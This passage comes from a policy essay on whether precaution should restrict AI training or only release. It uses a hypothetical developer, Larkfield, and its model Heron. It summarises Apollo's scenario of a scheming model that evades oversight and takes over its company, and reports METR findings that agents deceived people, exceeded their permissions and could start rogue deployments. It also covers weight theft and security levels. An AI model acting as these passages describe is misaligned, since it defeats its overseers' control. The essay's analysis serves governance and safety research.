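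This argument is about the later part of training, so an official who accepted it could still let Larkfield pretrain Heron, provided that Larkfield kept the weights secure and didn't give the model tools. The official could then examine the results of an escape test before deciding whether the run could continue. Anthropic asks testers to have the model itself try to escape from the sandbox, under close supervision and without internet access, before an evaluation begins. Larkfield could do this at the end of March, after pretraining, but would have to repeat it during reinforcement learning, because Heron will probably be much better at escaping by June.

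## Use inside the company before release

While Heron is in training, Larkfield tries to keep it away from important systems. When the company's researchers start using it in June, they deliberately connect it to such systems, because Heron needs to see Larkfield's code to help write it. From then on, Heron could do damage without escaping from a sandbox. Restrictions on deployment cover this period only if "deployment" includes use inside the company.

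### Why developers use their best models first

A company can use a new model as soon as it works, while customers have to wait for safeguards, testing and a finished product. Stix and colleagues, writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, expect companies to gain a stronger reason to keep their best models in-house. Researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers, so a model that can do part of their job may be worth more inside the company than on the market. They imagine a company going from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. Releasing a model also lets rivals buy access to it and benefit from it. If the first company to build a human-level AI will take most of the market, it might make sense for a company to sell nothing until it has built one.

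Anthropic hasn't gone that far, as its release of Fable 5 shows. But on 15 July 2026, outsiders couldn't use its most capable model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls it Model 2 and rates it slightly above Mythos 5 overall.

Stix and colleagues describe three levels of internal use. Staff can ask a model questions, give it part of a project, or let it work and make decisions on its own. At an AI company, this work includes writing code, preparing data, running experiments and building the software that trains the next model. They also explain that an internal model might have weaker safeguards because safeguards often make a model less useful, and because failures that only employees see do less harm to a company's reputation. Researchers also experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply even with harmful requests.

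### Losing control of automated research

In the first of Apollo's two main scenarios, a company uses AI to speed up AI research and loses control of the result. Stix and colleagues start from an estimate that algorithms improve threefold each year, so developers can match last year's performance with a third of the computing power. They then suppose that using AI for research raises this to ninefold a year. At that rate, a threefold improvement takes half a year (9^0.5 = 3). They call this tripling the rate of progress, but measured by time the rate doubles, because a year's progress now takes six months.

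Each new model takes over research from the old one and may speed it up further. Staff have less time to test a model before a better one arrives, and they come under pressure to approve work they don't fully understand.

Speed alone doesn't take control away from anyone. The scenario also needs a model that pursues aims its developers didn't intend and hides them, which researchers call scheming. Stix and colleagues describe roughly this sequence:

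1. Managers give a model the open-ended task of improving AI research. It does very well, for example by cutting training costs to a third, so they give it more computing power and more independence.
2. The model runs into ethics reviews, legal checks and people who want to change its task. Getting around these obstacles produces better results, and its training rewards better results.
3. Over many rounds, gaining resources and avoiding oversight become stable habits. In the extreme case they displace the original task.
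4. The model acquires influence over computing systems and over its own successors, while appearing to do what the company wants.
5. When people finally notice, they can't take control back. By then the model might be able to take over the company or attack critical infrastructure.

Managers could take the first step for ordinary business reasons. The later steps are much more speculative, and the last one requires a model that can resist a company determined to shut it down.

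### Gaining power out of public view

In Apollo's other main scenario, the model can be perfectly obedient, and the danger comes from the people who control it. A company speeds up its research through better software, without unusual purchases of chips or electricity that would alert outsiders. The company then has AI workers that it can copy at will and that never stop working, and it can compete in almost any industry. Regulators respond too slowly, and employees lose bargaining power because the company needs fewer of them.

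Stix and colleagues think a company's use of its models before release could threaten elected governments in two ways. A government might come to depend on the company's systems for strategic work, so that power shifts without anyone planning it. Or an executive and a few trusted researchers, with unrestricted access to the newest model, might use it for their own ends. A coup that relied on AI would need the cooperation of far fewer people than an ordinary coup, so there would be fewer who might refuse.

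There is little direct evidence for this scenario, but one part of it has become more credible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's faster progress in the autumn of 2026 and confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. Anyone tracking only the size of Anthropic's training runs would have missed the change.

This is a problem for rules that restrict training based on its cost or size. It is equally serious for an approval requirement before internal use if the company's executives control the approval, because in this scenario they are the people the requirement needs to stop. Someone outside the company would have to know that the model exists and what it is doing.

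### METR's examination of four companies

METR tested whether something like the start of the first scenario had become possible. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether agents based on these models could launch a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents operates without anyone having approved it or knowing about it. It also considered whether they would have a reason to do so and a chance to try.

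METR concluded that between 16 February and 16 March, internal agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but couldn't have made them highly robust. Its *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the agents couldn't have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. They could complete some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but were much worse at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes the models as "comically bad" at key parts of the process.

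On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the job or appear to finish it. But METR knew of no case, outside artificial scenarios, in which agents had done something egregious to gain long-term power. These findings give some support to the second step of Apollo's sequence but none yet to the third.

A small rogue deployment that staff can shut down is far less serious than a catastrophe. But METR expected the gap to narrow substantially within months, and planned to repeat the assessment late in 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face less than four months after the assessment period ended.

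A company could withdraw silently from METR's exercise at any time before it approved the publication of its non-public information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. Companies could also redact or anonymise details, and METR noted these changes only when it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. METR left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to the overall assessment. It admits that its need for good relations with the companies influenced such choices.

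The companies had no right to veto the report, however, and METR stands by its conclusions. The companies' right to withdraw seems the most serious weakness, because the company with the worst results would have had the most reason to withdraw.

### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

In August Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models to be low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, points out that the company's previous assessment was "very low". In October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), whose best guess was that Anthropic was right.

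They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or its attempts to train good behaviour. They thought Anthropic's case fell well short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. Examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

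Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions during Anthropic's review.

Their reason for agreeing is reassuring about the models Anthropic had in July, but it may not apply to later ones. If a model is safe to use because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that reason no longer holds once the company trains a sufficiently capable successor. This favours restricting training. But Larkfield doesn't have to use Heron just because it has finished training it. It can test whether Heron still has the relevant weaknesses, and keep it out of the codebase if those weaknesses are gone or the tests are inconclusive.

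Tests are likely to be inconclusive. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Someone at Larkfield would have to use their own judgement, probably while colleagues waited to use the model.

### A gate before internal use

Giving a company's staff access to a model requires a decision made on a specific date. Brinsa reports that METR used the day each model became available to most Anthropic employees to place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. A regulator could attach a requirement to the same event. Anthropic already has a review process before internal deployment, and the 24 hours it set aside to test Mythos Preview amounted to a short check of this kind.

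Stix and colleagues recommend a more demanding version, in which a company would test for scheming before internal use, limit who could use the model and for what, and set up a dedicated board and team to oversee these decisions. It would also share key information with selected government agencies and plan with them for emergencies.

Larkfield could allow internal use of Heron in stages. In the first week, Heron might answer researchers' questions without any access to the company's systems. Later it might write code that engineers check before it runs. Larkfield could still refuse to let Heron change the monitoring software, however well it had done at everything else. A ban on training would rule out all of these uses, including answering questions in the first week.

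Precaution has to apply before a company uses a model internally, because waiting until release would be too late for much of the danger. Anthropic argues in its risk report that catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misalignment is less likely to come from external use than from internal use. So even a company that thinks the overall risk is low gives little support to the claim that nothing catastrophic can happen before release.

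A gate that exists only on paper is also not enough. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. One such lapse doesn't show that gates can't work, and Anthropic did disclose it. But an official who relied on Larkfield's gate would want a way to check who had permission to do what, and whether the monitors were running.

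### When one model helps train the next

Suppose Larkfield uses Heron to build a successor called Egret. Heron writes training code, produces data and runs experiments. This work is both internal use of Heron and part of training Egret, so a rule that restricts internal use but not training looks incoherent in this case.

How far this has already happened depends on how much of AI research is automated. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase.

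Apollo's 2025 example also had research going twice as fast, but it concerned algorithmic efficiency rather than task scores. The estimate from benchmark scores is very uncertain. METR's main analysis gave 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of them fitted the data about equally well. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 may also have made the later speedup look larger than it was. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

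Individual researchers report a much larger effect. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but it is compatible with the lower figure, because if AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go about twice as fast. An experiment that takes minutes to write may still have to wait for chips, and someone still has to decide whether it was worth running. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that a large rise in the amount of code a company writes may mean a smaller rise in research speed, though some colleagues disagree.

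For now, AI seems mostly to help people do research, although Anthropic's staff described early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training. Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks, according to a critic's list quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The figure depends on how Anthropic defines leading a task, but it suggests that people still lead most of these tasks.

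Training and internal use therefore overlap but remain separate activities. Larkfield's executives still decide whether to start training Egret, and its managers still decide whether Heron may work on it. The feedback loop in Apollo's scenario requires both approvals, so refusing either would break it. But refusing to train Egret restricts more than this danger requires, because it would also stop people from building Egret without Heron's help.

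Keeping Heron out of AI research would still slow development considerably. If METR's 80% is right, then on a simple reading Anthropic would progress at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help, instead of twice that rate. Few companies would accept that slowdown while their rivals carried on. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly urged the industry to slow down during the period METR was studying. Companies would find it easier to keep a restriction that applied to all of them.

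The restriction could also be narrower than a ban on all research use. If Heron makes Egret's training software run faster, engineers can measure the improvement and inspect the code. But if Heron writes Egret's safety tests or helps grade them, Larkfield will rely on Heron's work to decide whether Egret is safe. If Heron has hidden aims, a gate before Egret's internal use might not catch the problem, because the evidence at that gate would be unreliable too. The restriction should therefore apply when managers decide what Heron may work on. An official asked to approve Egret's training run would also have good reason to ask which parts Heron had built and who had checked them.

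The objection shows that a rule about internal use has to include some conditions on training, but not that the rule has to forbid training.

Any of these gates is harder to operate when development speeds up. If Larkfield goes from producing a new model every year to producing one every six months, a six-week review grows from about a ninth of the time between models to nearly a quarter. Companies may also be slow to notice how fast their research is moving. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while in the private version of its report it described exceeding that factor as plausible.

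METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's February report for inadequately supporting its case that automated research posed little risk, partly because that case neglected acceleration short of full automation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR thinks those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by that date, and it published this view nearly four months afterwards. If Larkfield's gate depended on a similar threshold, Heron could have worked on Egret for months before anyone agreed that the gate should have closed.

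If later models begin to choose and launch training runs themselves, there may be no separate human decision left where a check could be placed. Larkfield would then have to restrict the whole process, including the training. The public evidence from October 2026 doesn't show that any company has reached that point, but much of the evidence that would settle whether Anthropic has is redacted.

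## Trained weights that can be stolen, copied or matched

A gate before internal use controls only what Larkfield's staff do with Heron. If someone steals the weights, or a rival company builds an equally capable model, people who never accepted Larkfield's rules will decide how to use the model.

### Why training is harder to undo than use

In its January 2025 essay, METR criticised AI companies and outside evaluators, including itself, for concentrating on tests before public release. Such tests do little to prevent theft, and they may come too late to prevent secret misuse by the developer's own employees. METR compared AI developers with dangerous-pathogen researchers and nuclear technology companies, which need strong security long before anyone uses their work.

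Thieves can also steal weights after training stops, which is why METR considers training less reversible than use. Suppose a regulator orders Larkfield in May to stop all work on Heron. The company can shut down its sandboxes that day, but dozens of checkpoints will still be on its servers. METR accepts that keeping a model secret gives some protection, presumably because thieves are less likely to look for something they haven't heard of. It still wants companies to tell the public more about unreleased models.

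Larkfield could obey the order by deleting Heron, but *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains why others might doubt that every copy was gone. A company may train a frontier model on 10,000 or 100,000 chips, with many copies of the weights spread across them, and it saves checkpoints throughout. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Even tamper-proof logs of the whole run might miss a copy, because attackers can sometimes reconstruct data from physical signals such as a chip's power use. The developer might also keep a copy, which would be much easier than stealing one from outside. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

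If nobody has copied Heron, deleting it removes the risk of theft, whether or not Larkfield can prove that it's gone. Being unable to prove deletion matters most between governments. The United States might train a dangerous model and then erase every copy, but China couldn't be sure of this and might train its own model in response. A domestic regulator can demand a company's records and question its staff, and may accept less than proof.

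Barnett also prefers to restrict training because training a model takes far more chips than running it. If Heron runs on eight chips, a cluster of 100,000 chips could run 12,500 copies, and someone with a single small rack could run one that no inspector would ever find. A government trying to contain a dangerous model would have to watch small clusters as well as large ones. Barnett thinks never training such a model would be far easier, and he proposes an international limit on training.

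How much the chip numbers matter depends on what a thief wants the model for. One copy of a model is enough to explain how to make a pathogen. Barnett also worries about models that automate AI research, which he thinks could produce rapid progress just by running. But a thief with eight chips would get little of that progress, so stealing a model to automate research probably makes sense only for someone who already has a large cluster.

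Barnett rates both developing and releasing a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, which seems to understate the difference between them. Officials know which company has the weights after training and can monitor it, whereas an open-weight release gives them to thousands of strangers. Training still reduces flexibility, in Sunstein's sense, by ruling out some later choices, but publication rules out nearly all of them.

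### Who could steal the weights

The risk of theft depends on who is trying and how well the company guards its computers. The non-profit research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts on security and AI and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, ranging from guessing passwords to bribing employees and seizing the building by force. Some are cheap. For $180, an attacker can buy a USB cable that gives full remote control of a device. RAND then defined five security levels, based on which attackers each level should be able to stop.

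| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login and access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate, opportunistic efforts | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them hard; two independent layers of security |
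| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

The same country can appear at both of the top levels. Leading states can mount more than 100 ordinary operations a year, but they put their full effort into only a handful of operations. Larkfield's security needs therefore depend partly on how badly a government wants Heron.

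The hardware limits at SL4 rely on the weights being large. If Heron takes up a terabyte and Larkfield lets only one megabyte a second leave the computers that hold it, a thief would need more than eleven days to copy it all, and someone might notice during that time. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits work and whether honest users could tolerate them. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some wanting no more than a few dozen.

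*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. In an undated talk, *Security*, the researcher Lisa Thiergart puts them slightly lower. She says most are finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and a few may have started on SL4. Outsiders can't fully check either estimate. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, for example, reasonably leaves out details of the company's current protections so as not to help attackers.

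If these estimates are right, leading developers can probably keep out criminals but not a capable government that makes a serious attempt. RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5, and thought doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from May 2026, is only the first revision of a detailed standard for SL5, so engineers are still working out what the level should require.

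AI is also changing what attackers at each level can do. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours. A criminal gang with a model like Mythos Preview might carry out an attack that only a state could have managed two years earlier. Defenders can use the same models to fix flaws first, as Anthropic's partners did, so it isn't clear which side will gain more.

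AI companies have also had smaller security lapses. A hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained information about its technology. In March 2026 Anthropic revealed Mythos Preview earlier than it intended by misconfiguring a website system, and later that month it accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. None of these lapses involved a model's weights, but they give little confidence in the companies' security.

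RAND reported that by 2024 at least one leading model, and perhaps two, had leaked irreversibly. It cites reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Both companies had already given copies to selected outsiders, so the leaks are weak evidence about the security of weights that never leave a developer's computers. They are better evidence that nobody can recall a model once it is circulating.

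The most tempting models to steal may be ones that no customer has used. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that companies should protect these first, because they include models without safeguards and models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. A rule that applies only at release could miss such models. For example, it would never have applied to Anthropic's Model 2, although in July a thief would have got more from Model 2 than from anything Anthropic sold. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company described it as one of many exploratory versions that it trains and evaluates without intending to release.

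### From a theft to a catastrophe

Suppose thieves have a 5% chance each year of stealing Heron's weights. The chance that Larkfield keeps them safe for three years is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, so the chance of theft is about 14%. Over ten years, the chance of theft would be about 40%. The 5% is invented for the example, and nobody has a reliable figure for a real company.

The risk of catastrophe from theft is lower than the 14% chance of theft itself, because the thief may only want to save on research, or may never do anything terrible with the model. To estimate that risk, Larkfield has to multiply the 14% by the chance that a theft leads to catastrophe. If one theft in ten would, the three-year risk is about 1.4%, which is over the 1% limit in the earlier example. If one in a hundred would, the risk is 0.14% and Heron passes easily. The risk equals the limit if about 7% of thefts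 would lead to catastrophe.

The chance that a theft leads to catastrophe is probably harder to estimate than the chance of theft. It depends on what someone else could do with Heron. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it to cause a catastrophe. That is the right standard for stolen weights, since a thief can continue training them.

Whether a stolen model spreads further also depends on who stole it. Anyone who beats SL3 is likely to be a state, which has good reasons to keep the model to itself, while a criminal gang would be more likely to sell or publish it. But the state would also have to guard the weights, and it might do so no better than Larkfield did.

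The danger from a theft should also fall as other models catch up. Suppose a theft would have a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe in Heron's first year, 4% in its second and 1% in its third, because by then anyone can download something similar. The three-year risk from theft is then about 0.7% instead of 1.4%. Less of the total risk therefore comes from Larkfield's decision to train Heron, but this doesn't make the world safer, because the similar models carry risks of their own.

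Larkfield can reduce the risk by keeping fewer sets of weights and deleting them sooner. If it erased Heron after a year, the chance of theft would be 5%, and it has little reason to keep dozens of old checkpoints even that long. RAND's SL2 measures already include monitoring every copy on the company's network. The risks for several models on the same servers can't simply be added together, though, because a thief could take all of them in one break-in.

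### Ways to spread capability without a theft

A rival can also benefit from Heron without taking its weights. The stage at which this becomes possible depends on what the rival needs.

| Route | What others need | When it can begin |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | A copy of the weights | During training, once a checkpoint is worth stealing |
| Distillation | A large number of the model's answers | Usually at hosted release, including limited release |
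| Open-weight release | A download | When the developer publishes the weights |
| Leaked methods | Knowledge of how the developer trains its models | During research before training, or during training |
| Competitive pressure | A belief that a stronger model is coming | When rivals learn of the plans or the training run |

An open-weight release is a deployment, so a check before release could stop it without restricting training. Distillation is harder to classify because the developer doesn't choose it. Customers get access for other purposes, and some use the model's answers to train a competing model.

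In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of doing this on an industrial scale. The agencies report in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) that the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

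The companies reportedly got around regional restrictions through a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations". They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. When an American company blocked one route, their software automatically switched to another. The agencies say that distillation considerably shortened development times and cut costs. They call DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data.

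According to the advisory, Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. Anthropic released Fable on 9 June, so Moonshot must have collected the data within four months. But some of the advisory's dates are imprecise. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025.

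The White House had made a similar accusation in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said distillation lets foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. The models may not match as closely as they appear to, because a model trained on another's answers can do well on the kinds of question its developers collected and worse on others.

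The skills in the advisory are also mostly commercial, such as programming, mathematics, legal work and customer service. Better programming could help with cyberattacks, but the advisory is weaker evidence that distillation spreads the most dangerous abilities. Someone distilling Fable would also collect fewer of its most dangerous answers because of its safeguards. A distilled model might still gain enough general skill for its new owners to develop the most dangerous abilities themselves.

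Distillation on this scale needs access to the model, and officials can restrict access without restricting training. Moonshot couldn't have collected billions of tokens from Model 2 while only Anthropic's staff could use it. The agencies recommend milder measures for models on sale. Companies could look for accounts whose usage jumps straight to the maximum, share information about campaigns with each other, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Altered answers could annoy honest customers who are wrongly suspected.

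But distillation can make a hosted release more like an open-weight one. Moonshot has published the weights of earlier Kimi models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers think China's embrace of open-weight models is narrowing the gap with the United States. If an official approves Heron's hosted release because Larkfield can always withdraw it, the official should also consider how much rivals will have learned by then.

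Leaked methods are harder to contain than weights or answers. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's approach to the techniques that improve AI systems, and find 44 ways these could leak. An important idea may fit into a few lines of code, and a researcher can reveal it in a short conversation. Protecting such ideas against the most capable states might require isolated offices and restrictions on travel and remote work, which few researchers would tolerate.

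Training Heron adds to what researchers could leak to rivals, even if the weights stay secure. A full-sized run shows which ideas still work at that size, and this is probably among the most valuable things a rival could learn. Banning the run wouldn't, however, stop a researcher from telling a friend what she had learned from smaller experiments.

News of a training run can create competitive pressure even if nothing else leaks. If rival executives hear that Larkfield has reserved 100,000 chips, they may order more of their own before Heron exists. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns of a race to the bottom on security, which would also make theft more likely. Competitive pressure is a good reason to think about training, because rivals will have been responding for months by the time Larkfield reaches a pre-release gate. This pressure is very hard to measure, though, and rivals would have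 had plenty of reasons to compete without Larkfield.

### How quickly rivals can catch up

Even without Larkfield's help, building a model as good as Heron gets cheaper over time, because researchers find better algorithms that need less computing power to reach the same level. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

This range makes a large difference after only two years. Suppose Larkfield used 10^27 operations to train Heron. At the slow rate, a rival could match it two years later with a ninth of that, or about 10^26 operations, which would still be a very large project. At the fast rate, the rival would need 1/3,600 of the original amount, or about 3 × 10^23 operations. That is roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, and hundreds of organisations could afford it.

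As a rough estimate from the same figures, a rival with a tenth of Larkfield's computing power would need a little over two years to catch up at the slow rate and about seven months at the fast one. The rival might catch up sooner by buying more chips or distilling Heron's answers. Kapoor and Narayanan judge that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, which fits the fast rate better, but they don't separate the effect of better algorithms from the effects of distillation or extra spending.

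If the trend continued for long enough, restrictions on large training runs would stop working. Barnett gives the extreme case of a dangerous model that someone could train on a single consumer chip. If such a chip can perform about 3 × 10^21 operations in a year, a year-long run could match Heron after roughly three years at the fast rate, or between eleven and twelve at the slow one. These dates are not reliable forecasts, since the trend may not last that long and a single chip has other limits, such as memory. But they show why a rule based on a fixed amount of computing power will need revising.

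Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) also accepts that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and suggests that lawmakers might eventually add a threshold based on capabilities. Barnett thinks governments would probably have to restrict some AI research to hold progress back for more than a few months. Such restrictions would go well beyond forbidding Heron's training run, because they would also cover people who never train a large model.

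### Requiring security before training

Someone who would restrict only deployment can reply that theft is a security problem and doesn't justify a ban on training. An official could instead require Larkfield to protect Heron's weights before training starts. RAND's levels cover the training environment as well as internal and public use, so the official could make SL4 a condition of the training licence. If this cut the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 0.5%, the three-year chance would fall from 14% to about 1.5%. If one theft in ten led to catastrophe, the three-year risk of catastrophe from theft would be about 0.15%.

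Companies have already made early security improvements without stopping training. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* described stronger protections for its model weights. Claude Sonnet 3.7, its most recent model at the time, hadn't required them, but Anthropic expected that later models might, and it released Claude Opus 4 with them in place. OpenAI's policy, as quoted in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, requires extra safeguards "during development" for models that have reached or are forecast to reach its "Critical" level, whether or not the company releases them. The essay criticizes the details as vague or missing.

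An official would need some way to enforce such a condition. In another report, RAND looked at how regulators get companies to follow security standards in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries. It found that a working system needs capable institutions, clear requirements, checks on compliance and a means of enforcement. Larkfield's word that it had reached SL4 would supply at most one of these.

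Timing is also a problem, because Larkfield needs the protection by the time it saves the first checkpoint that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and nobody can say in advance which one that will be. The safe course is to have everything in place in January, designed for the most capable model Heron might plausibly become, but some of the measures RAND describes would take years to install.

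This reply is least convincing for a model that needs SL5. If no company can reach that level, requiring it before training bans training the model until one can. Supporters of the deployment argument might accept this ban because it would end once engineers solved the problem. They would then be agreeing that precaution can restrict training, at least for models that the most capable states would make a top priority to steal.

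They have a better point about what happens after training. Larkfield has to keep a hosted model on computers that customers can reach, which limits how far it can isolate the weights. RAND requires complete isolation at SL5, except for models in production use. If Larkfield doesn't release Heron, it can disconnect the weights from the internet and give very few people access to them. So restricting deployment also makes theft less likely, though it can't protect the checkpoints Larkfield produced during training.

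### If a rival would soon build the same thing

Another reply is that forbidding Heron achieves little if a competitor will train a similar model next year. Barnett partly agrees. He warns that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals, and concludes that lasting restraint would have to be international. Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* began in 2023 as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In 2026 the company set out recommendations for the whole industry that it said it "cannot commit to following" alone.

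If abstaining from training only delays the danger, its supporters have to say how much good the delay does. Suppose that once someone has a model like Heron, the chance of catastrophe rises by two percentage points a year. A six-month delay then avoids about one percentage point of risk during those months. If the danger starts later but lasts just as long, the total risk is unchanged, though people will have had six more months of safety.

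The benefit is larger if others do useful work during the delay. Suppose hospitals are repairing their software and will finish on a fixed date whatever Larkfield does. Each month without Heron then removes a month in which attackers could use it against unrepaired systems. If the hospitals will start repairs only after seeing what a dangerous model can do, they gain very little from the delay. They might do better if a careful company builds the model first and uses it to find the flaws, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Anyone who wants Larkfield to abstain should therefore be able to name the work that others will finish before Larkfield's rivals finish their model.

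If Larkfield is more careful than the next developer in line, abstaining may only hand the lead to a worse one. But every company is inclined to think it is the more careful one, and Larkfield's executives have an obvious interest in believing it.

People who make this reply often measure how far behind rivals are today and assume they would take just as long without a leader to follow, which probably underestimates the delay. If the US agencies are right that distillation saves Chinese developers a lot of time, some of those developers are close behind because American companies released stronger models for them to copy. Without Heron's answers to train on or news of what Larkfield had achieved, Larkfield's rivals might need two years instead of one.

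Withholding Heron's answers would also prevent the copying, so this argument counts against releasing Heron as much as against training it. The reply about rivals applies to both too, because if another company will soon sell a similar model, keeping Heron off the market also only gains time. Someone who thinks competition makes a ban on training pointless can't easily defend a check before release, unless gaining time that way has fewer drawbacks.

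Theft also matters less when rivals are advancing quickly, because a stolen Heron loses its advantage sooner. It's inconsistent to argue both that training is intolerable because thieves could cause a catastrophe with Heron for many years, and that everyone will have an equivalent model within months. The case for restricting training because of theft is strongest when the developer is far ahead, its model would be dangerous in almost anyone's hands, and the developer's security is too weak to stop the people who want to steal it.

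## How biology and physics divide making from releasing

Regulators in other fields have had to decide whether precaution should restrict making a dangerous thing or only releasing it. European law allows scientists to make most genetically modified organisms in a sealed laboratory with little paperwork, but nobody may release one without permission. American policy on pathogens now tries to stop scientists from creating the most dangerous ones at all. With particle colliders, the feared disaster would happen during the experiment, so physicists had to settle the question of safety before switching the machine on.

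### Modified organisms inside and outside the laboratory

The European Union's *Directive 2009/41/EC* (2009) governs the "contained use" of genetically modified micro-organisms, such as bacteria and viruses. The term covers modifying a micro-organism, as well as growing, storing, transporting and destroying one that has already been modified. The use is contained if specific measures limit the organism's contact with people and the environment.

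Before starting, users assess the risk of their work and place it in one of four classes.

| Class | Risk | What the user must do first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | Notify the authority once, about the premises |
| 2 | Low | Notify the authority of the work, and wait up to 45 days if the premises are new to this class |
| 3 | Moderate | Get written consent, which can take up to 90 days |
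| 4 | High | Get written consent, as for class 3 |

If the class is in doubt, the user must apply the stricter measures until there is enough evidence to relax them. Users also need an emergency plan wherever a failure of containment could seriously endanger people outside, and they must report accidents immediately. European law therefore restricts making the riskiest micro-organisms by requiring a licence. Citing it as a precedent for leaving AI training alone overlooks that requirement.

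The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) governs the other half, deliberate release. Its preamble states that living organisms may reproduce and cross borders once released, and that the effects may be irreversible. The directive invokes the precautionary principle by name and requires consent before any release. Developers are supposed to proceed "step by step", reducing containment and enlarging the release only if earlier results justify it.

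Which of the two directives applies depends on whether the organism is contained, not on who has it. A laboratory that sends a modified microbe to another laboratory for contained work has not placed it on the market. California's AI law, by contrast, depends mostly on whether a third party gets access. Under the European approach, outside evaluators who ran Heron in a sealed sandbox would be doing contained work, while Larkfield's own researchers would be starting something like a field trial when they connected it to the company's code in June. Containment seems a better boundary for catastrophic harm, because the damage Heron could do depends on what it can reach, not on who employs its users.

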